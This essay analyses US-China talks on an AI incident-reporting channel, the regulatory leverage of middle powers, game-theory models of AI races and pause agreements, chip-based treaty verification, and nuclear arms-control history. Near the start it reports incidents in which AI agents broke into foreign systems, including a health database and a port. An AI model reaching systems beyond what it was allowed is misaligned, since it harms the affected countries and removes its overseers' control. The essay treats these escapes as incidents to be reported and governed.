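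This requires the American government to know about the escape. A government cannot pass on news that a company has not reported, and Australia learned only months later that an OpenAI agent had entered its health database. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents to the government within a few hours would make the channel much more useful, and either country could adopt such a law without the other's agreement.

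The Chinese government would also have to believe the message. A state that had deliberately attacked the port would have good reason to call it an accident. Details that the engineers can check, such as server addresses or a record of the agent's commands, are therefore more convincing than an assurance. But those details may reveal how the company's systems work, and the American government might hesitate to give them to its main rival.

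The agreement would also need a threshold for what counts as an incident. Counting every odd test result would produce so many alerts that officials would soon stop reading them, but waiting for proven damage would mean that most warnings came too late.

A communication channel between the two governments cannot limit how large a system either country trains or give inspectors access to a data centre. Neither government can use it to verify that the other's next model is safe, because it carries only what the sender chooses to send. It also helps only after control of a system has failed. This is useful when an agent breaks into one port over several days, but much less so when a system could do irreversible harm in minutes.

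Even so, the channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Neither side has to give up a capability, and agreements of that kind have fared best for other technologies.

### What had followed by early December

Both governments left the details for November. A Chinese official involved in the talks blamed a shortage of time in September, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. For the next round, the commentary proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. Finally, they would open the discussion to more countries. A penalty for failing to report would make reporting an obligation rather than a courtesy,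 so it is interesting that a semi-official Chinese source raised the issue, though the commentary does not bind the government.

In a speech in early November, Bessent said the United States wanted the channel to let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reports in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

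Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports.

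The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader but vaguer than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Major" is undefined, and someone who approves a list of targets that a machine has drawn up in seconds is arguably involved. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but does not mention a military agreement. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

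By early December there was no public record of a separate November session of the Dialogue. Officials may have treated the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange, met without announcing it, or let the date pass. Abiri (2026) had already looked beyond the channel on 24 November in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin that urged the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would address the channel's main weakness, because checks before release could prevent some of the incidents that the channel only allows the countries to report.

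The two countries kept competing throughout. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent saw no conflict between these limits and the military understanding. He said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Both governments seem willing to talk about accidents while they compete, but competition makes accidents more likely if it leaves developers less time for testing.

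NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) and Reuters report that the presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The tariff truce will be on the agenda, so the meeting will also show how far the AI talks depend on trade.

### The case for middle powers

An agreement between the United States and China leaves out everyone else their AI systems may harm. Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, offered other countries an alternative in a speech at Davos in January 2026, arguing that middle powers are not helpless in a contest between superpowers as long as they work together. IPS Journal summarises the speech and the reply from critics that middle powers have often treated their own neighbours badly.

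The political scientist Amitav Acharya made a related argument for a "World Minus One", in which other states keep international institutions going without the United States and perhaps reform them. Suzanne Nossel of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs expects such a world to be "a mess". She thinks that China lacks the legitimacy to replace the United States and that Europe lacks the strength.

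For AI, the economic version of Carney's argument is the most convincing. Suppose a developer earns 4% of its revenue in each of ten countries. If one country requires an outside safety test before release, the developer can withdraw and lose 4% of its revenue. If all ten require the same test, the developer would lose 40% by withdrawing, but could meet every country's requirement by passing a single test. The ten countries don't need a treaty with the United States or China, but they do need to write the same rule and keep to it when a developer threatens to leave.

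Anton Leicht, a sceptic whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks these states have much less leverage than this suggests. The European Union, which has the strongest AI law among them, has repeatedly delayed parts of it. The American government will resist foreign rules on its AI companies. Middle powers also face the disruption from AI while earning few of the profits. He advises them to regulate how people and companies use AI rather than how advanced models are built.

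Another objection, a technical one, is that the European Union's rules on AI may not spread to other countries as its data protection law did. Many companies rebuilt their systems to comply with that law and then found it cheaper to use the same systems everywhere. An AI developer can instead sell the same model in every country and write extra documents only for European regulators. Others reply that the safety measures in the Union's code of practice apply to the model itself. Who is right probably depends on the rule. A developer can easily write a risk assessment for European regulators alone, but it has little reason to train a second, less safe model for the rest of the world.

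The countries with the strongest leverage may have other priorities. The Netherlands, home of ASML, could do more than almost any other middle power to slow the production of advanced chips. But in June it joined Pax Silica, which aims to keep chip supplies moving. The Pax Silica declaration is not binding, but using ASML to press the United States for safety rules would put the Dutch government at odds with the group.

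### What twenty jurisdictions have written into their rules

Schwab and colleagues examined what such countries have already done. They define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but still influences how others deploy or regulate models. They take their threshold for a frontier model from a Californian law, which sets it at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. France and Canada count as middle powers because the models of Mistral AI and Cohere appear to fall below this threshold.

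The study covers 20 jurisdictions, including the European Union, up to 30 July 2026. Its unit is the single provision, such as one duty within a law or one recommendation within a national strategy. The researchers looked for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas that follow a model's life:

1. assessing severe risks in advance
2. testing the model and verifying the results
3. banning certain uses or abilities and detecting breaches
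4. reporting serious incidents

They also recorded when a jurisdiction had nothing in an area, which many surveys of AI law leave out.

The coordination that Carney wants partly exists on paper. Sixteen of the 20 have provisions in at least three areas, and 11 have at least one in all four. But only five have more than one provision in every area, and only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI, so a developer might dispute whether they apply to its model. The most careful definitions tend to be in nonbinding guidance and strategy papers.

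The bans illustrate the difference between regulating use and regulating models. A country can punish someone who uses AI to make a fake video of a politician, or it can forbid the release of any model that gives expert help with a biological weapon. Rules about what a person does with a system outnumber rules about what a system can do by nearly four to one. Rules about use are easier for a country without its own developers to enforce, because the offender is often within reach of its police. But enforcement usually begins after someone has caused harm, which is too late for a biological attack.

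In the real sample, only the European Union legally requires developers to evaluate their models. This is a serious problem for the middle-power argument, because all ten countries in the example had a binding rule.

The mapping shows that middle powers have hardly used their leverage, but not how much they have, so it does not establish that Leicht is right about leverage. A government may have no binding rule because it expects developers to ignore one, because it wants investment more, or because its parliament has not finished writing one. Kenya and Nigeria, for instance, are still drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in the sample. The count also gives a European rule that covers 27 countries the same weight as a clause in a small state's strategy, so it may understate the force of existing measures. The study is a working paper, and its dataset is still changing.

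Schwab and colleagues conclude that single countries can't write treaties that constrain the leading laboratories, but can build the institutions and rules to support them. Without waiting for global agreement on which abilities to ban, a country could set up an office that receives incident reports, use the same form as its neighbours, and give its testing body the power to demand answers. If a treaty came later, inspectors and reporting rules would already exist.

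Middle powers can leave others out too. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI treaty. Five were Latin American, the other six were rich countries, and none were from Africa or South-East Asia. Ghana and Cameroon became observers on the responsible committee in 2025, after the text was final.

### First steps or rival blocs

Small groups could lead to wider rules if a few countries agree on a test or a reporting form, others copy it because it works, and a worldwide body eventually adopts what most of them already do. Some evidence fits this account. The G7 leaders, the United States and China, and several speakers in the Security Council all took up incident reporting within four months. The middle powers' rules already deal with similar issues. Even the Chinese commentary on the November talks called for more countries to take part.

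The competing account is that each great power is trying to win customers. Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization are each led by a country that wants to sell or share its technology, and an American official has publicly attacked the Chinese organisation. If partners come to depend on one side's chips, models and technical standards, they will find it hard to accept a worldwide rule that the leader opposes. The tightening of chip controls in November fits this account better than the first.

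At present, the evidence for blocs is stronger in trade than in safety. Neither group is known to have rules on severe risk, so their rules cannot yet conflict. The danger is that in a few years each may have adopted its own definition of an incident or its own safety tests. Passing a safety test in Shanghai would then count for nothing in Washington, and a worldwide agreement would have to replace two existing systems with one.

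Several events over the next year or two would help to tell the accounts apart:

| Subject | Sign of first steps | Sign of rival blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Countries join both the American and the Chinese group | A leader makes its partners choose |
| Definition of an incident | The United States and China publish one, and others adopt it | Each group writes its own |
| Safety tests | The institutes' network and Chinese laboratories test a model together | Each side accepts only its partners' results |
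| Warnings | The two powers also alert other countries at risk | Warnings go only to the rival or to allies |
| Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | Both powers accept a common safety standard | One of them blocks it or signs only an empty text |

Membership will be the easiest sign to observe but the least informative. A government can join two groups because both offer money, and belonging to both might show only that neither requires much of its members. A shared definition of an incident would be stronger evidence, because each government would have to accept that some of its own companies' failures count as incidents.

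Both accounts could also be wrong, because a small group can go on meeting after it has lost the ability to change anything. IPS Journal uses Nossel's phrase "zombie multilateralism" for organisations in this state. If the incident channel still has no staff, no threshold and no recorded use by the end of 2027, it will have been neither a first step nor a weapon of one bloc. Governments could keep a successful warning secret, so the channel's use may be hard to observe. The next escape of an AI agent into foreign systems would provide better evidence if the affected country later disclosed when it learned of the escape and who told it.

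## Models of whether rival states can hold to an AI agreement

The incident channel between the United States and China can help only after something has gone wrong. A limit on dangerous systems would ask more of both governments, because each would have to give up an advantage without being sure that the other had done the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when such an agreement would last without a higher authority to enforce it. It can also test a common argument about the decline of multilateral cooperation:

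1. Some risks of advanced AI cross borders.
2. No state can remove those risks alone.
3. States can coordinate against them only through worldwide institutions.
4. Worldwide institutions are weakening.
5. The prospects for controlling these risks are therefore getting worse.

There is good evidence that the risks from AI cross borders and that no state can remove most of them alone. The weakening of multilateral cooperation is clear in the UN's finances and in American support, but much less clear in membership.

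The argument depends most on the claim that coordination needs worldwide institutions. If a few governments can keep an agreement among themselves, those institutions could weaken a great deal without making AI harder to control. The conclusion might still be true for another reason, such as governments trusting the United States less after watching it leave treaties.

### Why early detection matters

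Suppose two governments have agreed to limit AI training, and each decides every year whether to keep the limit or secretly break it. Each gets 3 points if both keep it and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that government gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single year, each government does better by cheating, whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore cheat and get 1 point each when they could have had 3, a situation known as the prisoner's dilemma.

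Repeating the game changes the result, because the victim can respond. Suppose each government keeps the limit until it discovers a breach and then races for ever. Let δ be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year. Keeping the limit is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, or 3/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 5 in the first year and 1 in each later year. If T is the temptation to cheat (5), R the reward for cooperation (3) and P the payoff when both race (1), cooperation holds when

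δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

This assumes that the victim notices the cheating after one round. If detection takes L rounds, the cheating state earns 5 points in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 0.5.

| Rounds before the victim notices | Lowest δ at which cooperation holds | Value of cheating if δ = 0.8 | Value of keeping the limit if δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 9.0 | 15 |
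| 2 | 0.71 | 12.2 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 16.8 | 15 |

The weight a government puts on the future, δ, depends on both its patience and how likely it thinks the game is to continue. A government might value next year at 0.9 of this one but see a 20% chance that a war or a decisive lead in AI will end the game before then. Its δ is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is high enough to sustain the agreement if cheating is discovered within two rounds, but not if discovery takes four.

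This model includes no worldwide institution. The other government punishes violations, so an institution can add only early detection, which others can also provide. Satellites can find a large data centre, though they reveal little about what it computes. Chip makers know whom they have supplied. A company's staff can report a secret project, and outside evaluators who work inside the company may notice one.

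Third countries are more likely to believe a neutral inspectorate than an accusation from one of the rivals. If the United States accused China of cheating, Brazil or Indonesia might want an independent finding before imposing sanctions. This credibility matters much more when many states have to punish a breach than when the victim can do it alone.

### Races without an agreement

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, with no agreement between them. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster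 at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If a team does not know anyone's capability, even its own, cutting its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, where e is the enmity between teams. But among n equal teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds a risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), and if μ/(en) exceeds 1, the team chooses complete safety. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger μ means that skill matters more relative to risk-taking, which makes every team more careful.

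With μ = 1, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the race model, surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how good their rivals are, because a team that learns it has a close rival has a new reason to cut corners. This result does not necessarily weaken the case for inspections, because the repeated game concerns different information: whether a rival government has kept a promise. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that a country had stayed within a limit while revealing as little as possible about how good its systems were.

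Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, 2026) find that the number of competitors has a similar effect among firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across cognitive tasks. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more on speed and less on safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

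Whether the race between states is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how governments weigh catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as one by assuming that a government's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is positive. Under this formula, a government that pauses alone always loses. When both sides have the same capability m, each scores (1 − ψ)m, so they gain from a joint pause only if ψ is greater than 1. Otherwise, the dilemma has to come from a danger the formula omits, such as catastrophe.

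*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the danger of losing control of AI in its model. Each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses, with no risk. The result depends mainly on how bad each government thinks a loss of control would be. If both fear it enough, each pauses regardless of what the other does. If neither does, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. At intermediate levels of fear, each may want to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake it.

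The same 15% risk of catastrophe could remove the temptation to cheat in the repeated game. Suppose getting ahead without an accident is worth 5 points and a catastrophe is worth −D. Cheating is then worth 0.85 × 5 − 0.15D, which is less than the 3 points for cooperation if D is greater than about 8.3. A government that thinks catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good would therefore not want to cheat on a partner it trusted. It might still race if it expected the partner to race, so the two sides would need reassurance more than punishment.

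Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The paper's model does not depend on that position. But the paper's evidence that fear of losing control is growing comes largely from researchers and the public, while governments would make the decision.

### How long a pause could last

Three models from 2026 examine restraint over time, and all find that slow detection can undo it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. The risk of disaster begins when the leading system gets ahead of safety research. "Pacing" means developing AI exactly as fast as safety research allows. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

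A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own progress and fall at rate β with its rival's. If the risk is constant once AI is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on how that risk compares with two thresholds, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If the risk is below 0.5, it is too small to hold the firms back, and joint pacing fails. If it is 1 or higher, they can sustain joint pacing however slowly they detect cheating. Between the two thresholds, joint pacing lasts only if each firm finds out soon enough that the other has sped up. For a risk of 0.75 and a discount rate of 3, the longest detection delay they can tolerate is about 0.27 of the time a firm needs to gain one unit of capability at full speed.

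Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm gains less by getting ahead of safety research.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model by the same economists, assumes that a firm which stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, provided that the risk eventually outweighs the profit from going further. If firms learn this slowly, they can keep racing until disaster. When each firm also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, somewhat faster detection can prevent early stopping. At moderate levels of trust, each firm waits for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Early stopping becomes possible again only when detection is faster still.

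Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how long a leading country would have to notice and respond to a rival's secret AI programme before the rival caught up. In the model, two countries agree to pause their most advanced work for three years while continuing safety research, and one starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because progress slows as there is less left to copy. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that begins later runs faster. It would need 8.6 months to catch up if it began after one year, and 5.7 months if it began after two.

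In Gan's example, keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating without getting caught 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If the chance of getting caught in time is p, a country that cheats can expect 3.2 − 2.2p. Monitoring therefore deters cheating once p reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Reaching that level takes more monitoring when there is less time to catch the cheating, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At the assumed cost, spending reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but could not begin if it cost twice as much.

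Countries with equal capabilities have less time. In the example, an agreement between them lasts 12.4 months if a 12-month lead would be decisive, and never starts if a six-month lead would be enough.

Gan chose these values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. At the 32% threshold, a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three, which many governments would find unacceptable. Gan also assumes that overtaking the leader during the pause is valuable in itself. With Gan's numbers, the leader would still reach the final milestone first after restarting, so the follower would gain much less from cheating if only finishing first mattered. It seems more generally true that a pause on training becomes harder to police while the stock of chips keeps growing. If the agreement also capped new chips, policing would get harder more slowly.

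The models differ on whether a greater risk of catastrophe makes an agreement easier to sustain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a high enough risk sustains restraint however long cheating takes to detect, because each firm fears disaster for its own sake and can slow down whenever it wants. In Gan's model, a country that cheats cannot stop its programme. When he raises the risk of catastrophe in a race to 80%, a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower knows this, so at first no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. An agreement becomes possible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and at the assumed cost it lasts until month 10.4. A government that wanted to use fear of catastrophe to support an agreement would therefore also need a response to cheating that is less dangerous than racing,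 such as sanctions.

### Why agreements with many members tend to be small or shallow

Agreements among many states face a different problem, which economists have studied mostly in environmental agreements. Barrett (1994) modelled agreements that no outside authority can enforce and concluded that they can achieve little when many countries share a resource.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that each of 100 countries can take a safety measure that reduces its own welfare by 2.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all of them took it, each would gain 97.5. Now suppose only three have joined an agreement to take it. Each gains 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other two would each lose 2.5 for a benefit of 2, so they would stop, and the country that left would lose its gain. The group of three is therefore stable. A fourth member would gain 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, but it could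 leave without causing the others to stop, and would then receive 3 without taking the measure. The agreement therefore stays at three countries, and almost all of the possible gain is lost.

If the measure costs 94.5 instead, groups of fewer than 95 countries gain nothing by adopting it, so the stable agreement has 95 members. But even if every country joined, each would gain only 5.5. In this model, agreements are either small or achieve little, and a treaty may have nearly universal membership because it requires little. The cybercrime convention and the permanent forum on cyber security both fit this description.

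Later work has weakened the result but not removed the problem. Karp and Simon (2012) show that it depends on particular assumptions about costs and benefits, and that large groups can be stable even when the gains are large. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, find that a small group can grow over time if its members cooperate only partly. They still see a trade-off between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lived and broad ones that are shallow and short-lived.

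A limit on the largest training runs also differs from the example because countries do not contribute equally. If two of them have about nine-tenths of the largest machines, the other 191 can add little by joining, at least at first. Members can also withhold advanced chips from countries that stay out. In the example, a country beyond the third always gains 1.5 by leaving. If it would also lose access to chips it valued at more than 1.5, it would stay, and all 100 countries could belong to a stable agreement. This would work only if the suppliers were willing to lose those sales and no one else could make the chips.

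### Two proposals and how they would check compliance

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute considers the danger of extinction so great that AI development should halt, possibly for decades. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions that would develop more gradually. Each country would regulate its own developers. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check those rules, and a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would deny advanced chips to countries whose rules the agency had not certified. The fourth is a joint project in which the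 United States and its allies would train the most advanced systems.

| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | A council of the United States and China, which others may join later | The United States and its allies, with agreements with adversaries as a late step |
| Limits on training | A ban above 10^24 computing operations, and approval and monitoring above 10^22 | No fixed ban, but scrutiny of the largest runs, starting at 10^26 operations |
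| Finding the chips | Supply records, intelligence, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers | A registry with an identity for each chip, custody records and random audits |
| Checking their use | Inspectors with continuing access to the chips, and a list of approved training methods | Usage reports, data-centre audits and technical tests of random chips |
| Pressure on countries outside | Loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption of their projects | Loss of advanced chips |

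In one test Belfield describes, an auditor sends a calculation without warning to a randomly chosen chip, which can answer in time only if it is not busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing. If a company is secretly using a tenth of its chips, 30 such tests have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. The tests cannot find a chip that the company never registered, so both proposals also track chips from the factory, and Scher and colleagues want to locate those already sold.

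The draft agreement requires any computing cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. It also restricts research into better training methods. Only some thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for that research, so governments would check mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This would be harder than counting chips, because a researcher can work out a new idea without a large cluster.

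Belfield relies more on an international body to detect violations. Scher and colleagues leave room for the United States and China to verify each other's compliance, so their draft fits the repeated game, in which the two rivals can detect violations themselves. Both proposals need more political support than exists. Scher and colleagues say so and suggest starting with transparency measures. Belfield wrote in September 2024, when he could build on American reporting rules for developers, but the present administration relies on voluntary measures.

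Detection also does little to stop a government that openly leaves an agreement and starts training the next day. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore compares agreements by how much the first country to break one would improve its chance of winning the race. If inspectors only monitor data centres, a country that leaves still has all of them ready to use. If the chips block forbidden work, the country must first alter or replace them, which gives others time to respond. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them would give others even more time, perhaps a decade or longer according to Scher and colleagues, but would also end many harmless uses of AI.

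### When dangerous training becomes cheap

Agreements that rely on counting chips also have to account for better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The estimate is two years old, and AI now helps with the research behind these improvements, so the decline may now be faster.

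The table starts with a model that today needs 10^26 operations and costs $100 million to train, and it assumes that the price of each operation stays the same. The last column shows how long training would take on 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed. A cluster of 16 H100s is the largest that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Cost | Time on 16 H100s |
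|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $100 million | 400 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $11 million | 44 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $1.2 million | 5 years |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 | $140,000 | 7 months |

Shortly after the fourth year, training the model takes too little computing to fall under the treaty's ban. By the sixth year, training it legally would still require approval, but someone could do it secretly on machines that no inspector visits. Governments could lower the limits, but to keep the same protection they would have to cut the permitted cluster to a third of its size each year. The limit would drop from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years, and inspectors would then have to watch individual computers. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research to prevent this. If the restrictions worked, the computing needed would fall more slowly than in the table.

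An agreement between two powers therefore covers less of the danger each year. A country with a ninth of the computing power that a dangerous system requires today could, two years from now, train one without buying another chip. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped development without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up with today's most advanced systems in a couple of years.

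The claim that coordination needs worldwide institutions becomes stronger with time. Two governments could begin to limit AI training on their own, but they could not keep the limit effective for long without bringing in or restraining many others. They might do this by controlling chip supplies instead of through a worldwide body, but that control weakens as training requires fewer chips.

### What the models leave out

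Most of these models treat a state as a single player with fixed aims. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), for instance, has two primary actors, the United States and China. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be players too. A government could intend to keep an agreement while one of its companies broke it, and the other state would have to decide whether to treat this as cheating.

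A state's aims and power can also change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise may be credible today because breaking it would have serious consequences for the United States, but an overwhelming lead could make those consequences trivial. The country's leaders may also change, or want different things once they have such power. The repeated game leaves out both problems because its payoffs stay the same in every round. But Patell and Guest point out that rivals would be unsure whether such a lead was possible or would last, so even partial reassurance might be enough to prevent a war.

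Some of the models' omissions make agreement look harder than it is. Governments deal with each other on many subjects, so they can punish cheating in ways other than racing. If the victim also cancelled a trade deal worth 1 point a year to the cheat, the payoff P in the repeated game would fall from 1 to 0, and the minimum weight that states must place on the future for the agreement to hold would fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

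Gan's model and the simple repeated game also leave out false alarms, since both assume that every report of cheating is true. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated. If every false alarm ends the agreement, it has only a 36% chance of lasting 20 years, even if neither side ever cheats. The parties would need a way to investigate before they respond, but investigation takes time, and in Gan's model the time available keeps shrinking.

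Inspection can also be dangerous for the country that allows it. Inspectors who confirm what a data centre is doing also learn where it is and how its owners protect it, which would help a rival attack it. Gan counts only the resources that countries spend on monitoring, so his model leaves out this risk.

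## What past agreements between rivals show

The first plan to control nuclear weapons, proposed in 1946, failed partly because Soviet leaders feared that foreign inspectors would expose their country's secrets. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Poor relations therefore do not rule out limits on a dangerous technology. But the later agreements required less of the two powers than the 1946 plan would have, and compliance with some was much easier to check than with others.

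### The Baruch Plan

In 1944, before the first nuclear explosion, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiating international control (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). In March 1946 advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, because inspectors would have to judge what each government-run plant was for. If only the authority could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation.

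Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, with no veto in the Security Council, and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The United States would keep its bombs until later stages. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, so that the United States would take the first risk instead of the Soviet Union. Countries would destroy their nuclear weapons within three months, and measures to check compliance would follow.

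Neither government had much hope for the negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American administration continued the talks only for propaganda. Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspections in November 1946, but he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. At the end of December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the proposals from being adopted.

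Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would have seemed to the Soviet Union a threat to its existence. They suggest a deal might have been easier if the two countries had been equally strong. American officials also felt little urgency, because many expected the United States to keep its nuclear monopoly for years. Two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

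The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, had much weaker powers. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. The agreements of the 1960s were partial in this way.

### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

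Radioactive fallout made nuclear testing a public issue. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks on a complete ban in 1958 and stopped testing while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The main dispute concerned underground explosions, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. The Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites and eventually reduced their demand to seven visits a year, but the Soviet Union offered two or three.

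The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both the American and Soviet governments. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. That July, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a test ban treaty in less than two weeks by leaving out underground tests. The treaty needed no inspectors because explosions in the air, in space and under water can be detected from abroad, for example by aircraft that collect radioactive dust.

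The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, and more than 100 other countries joined it. France and China refused, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not slow the arms race, since both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before.

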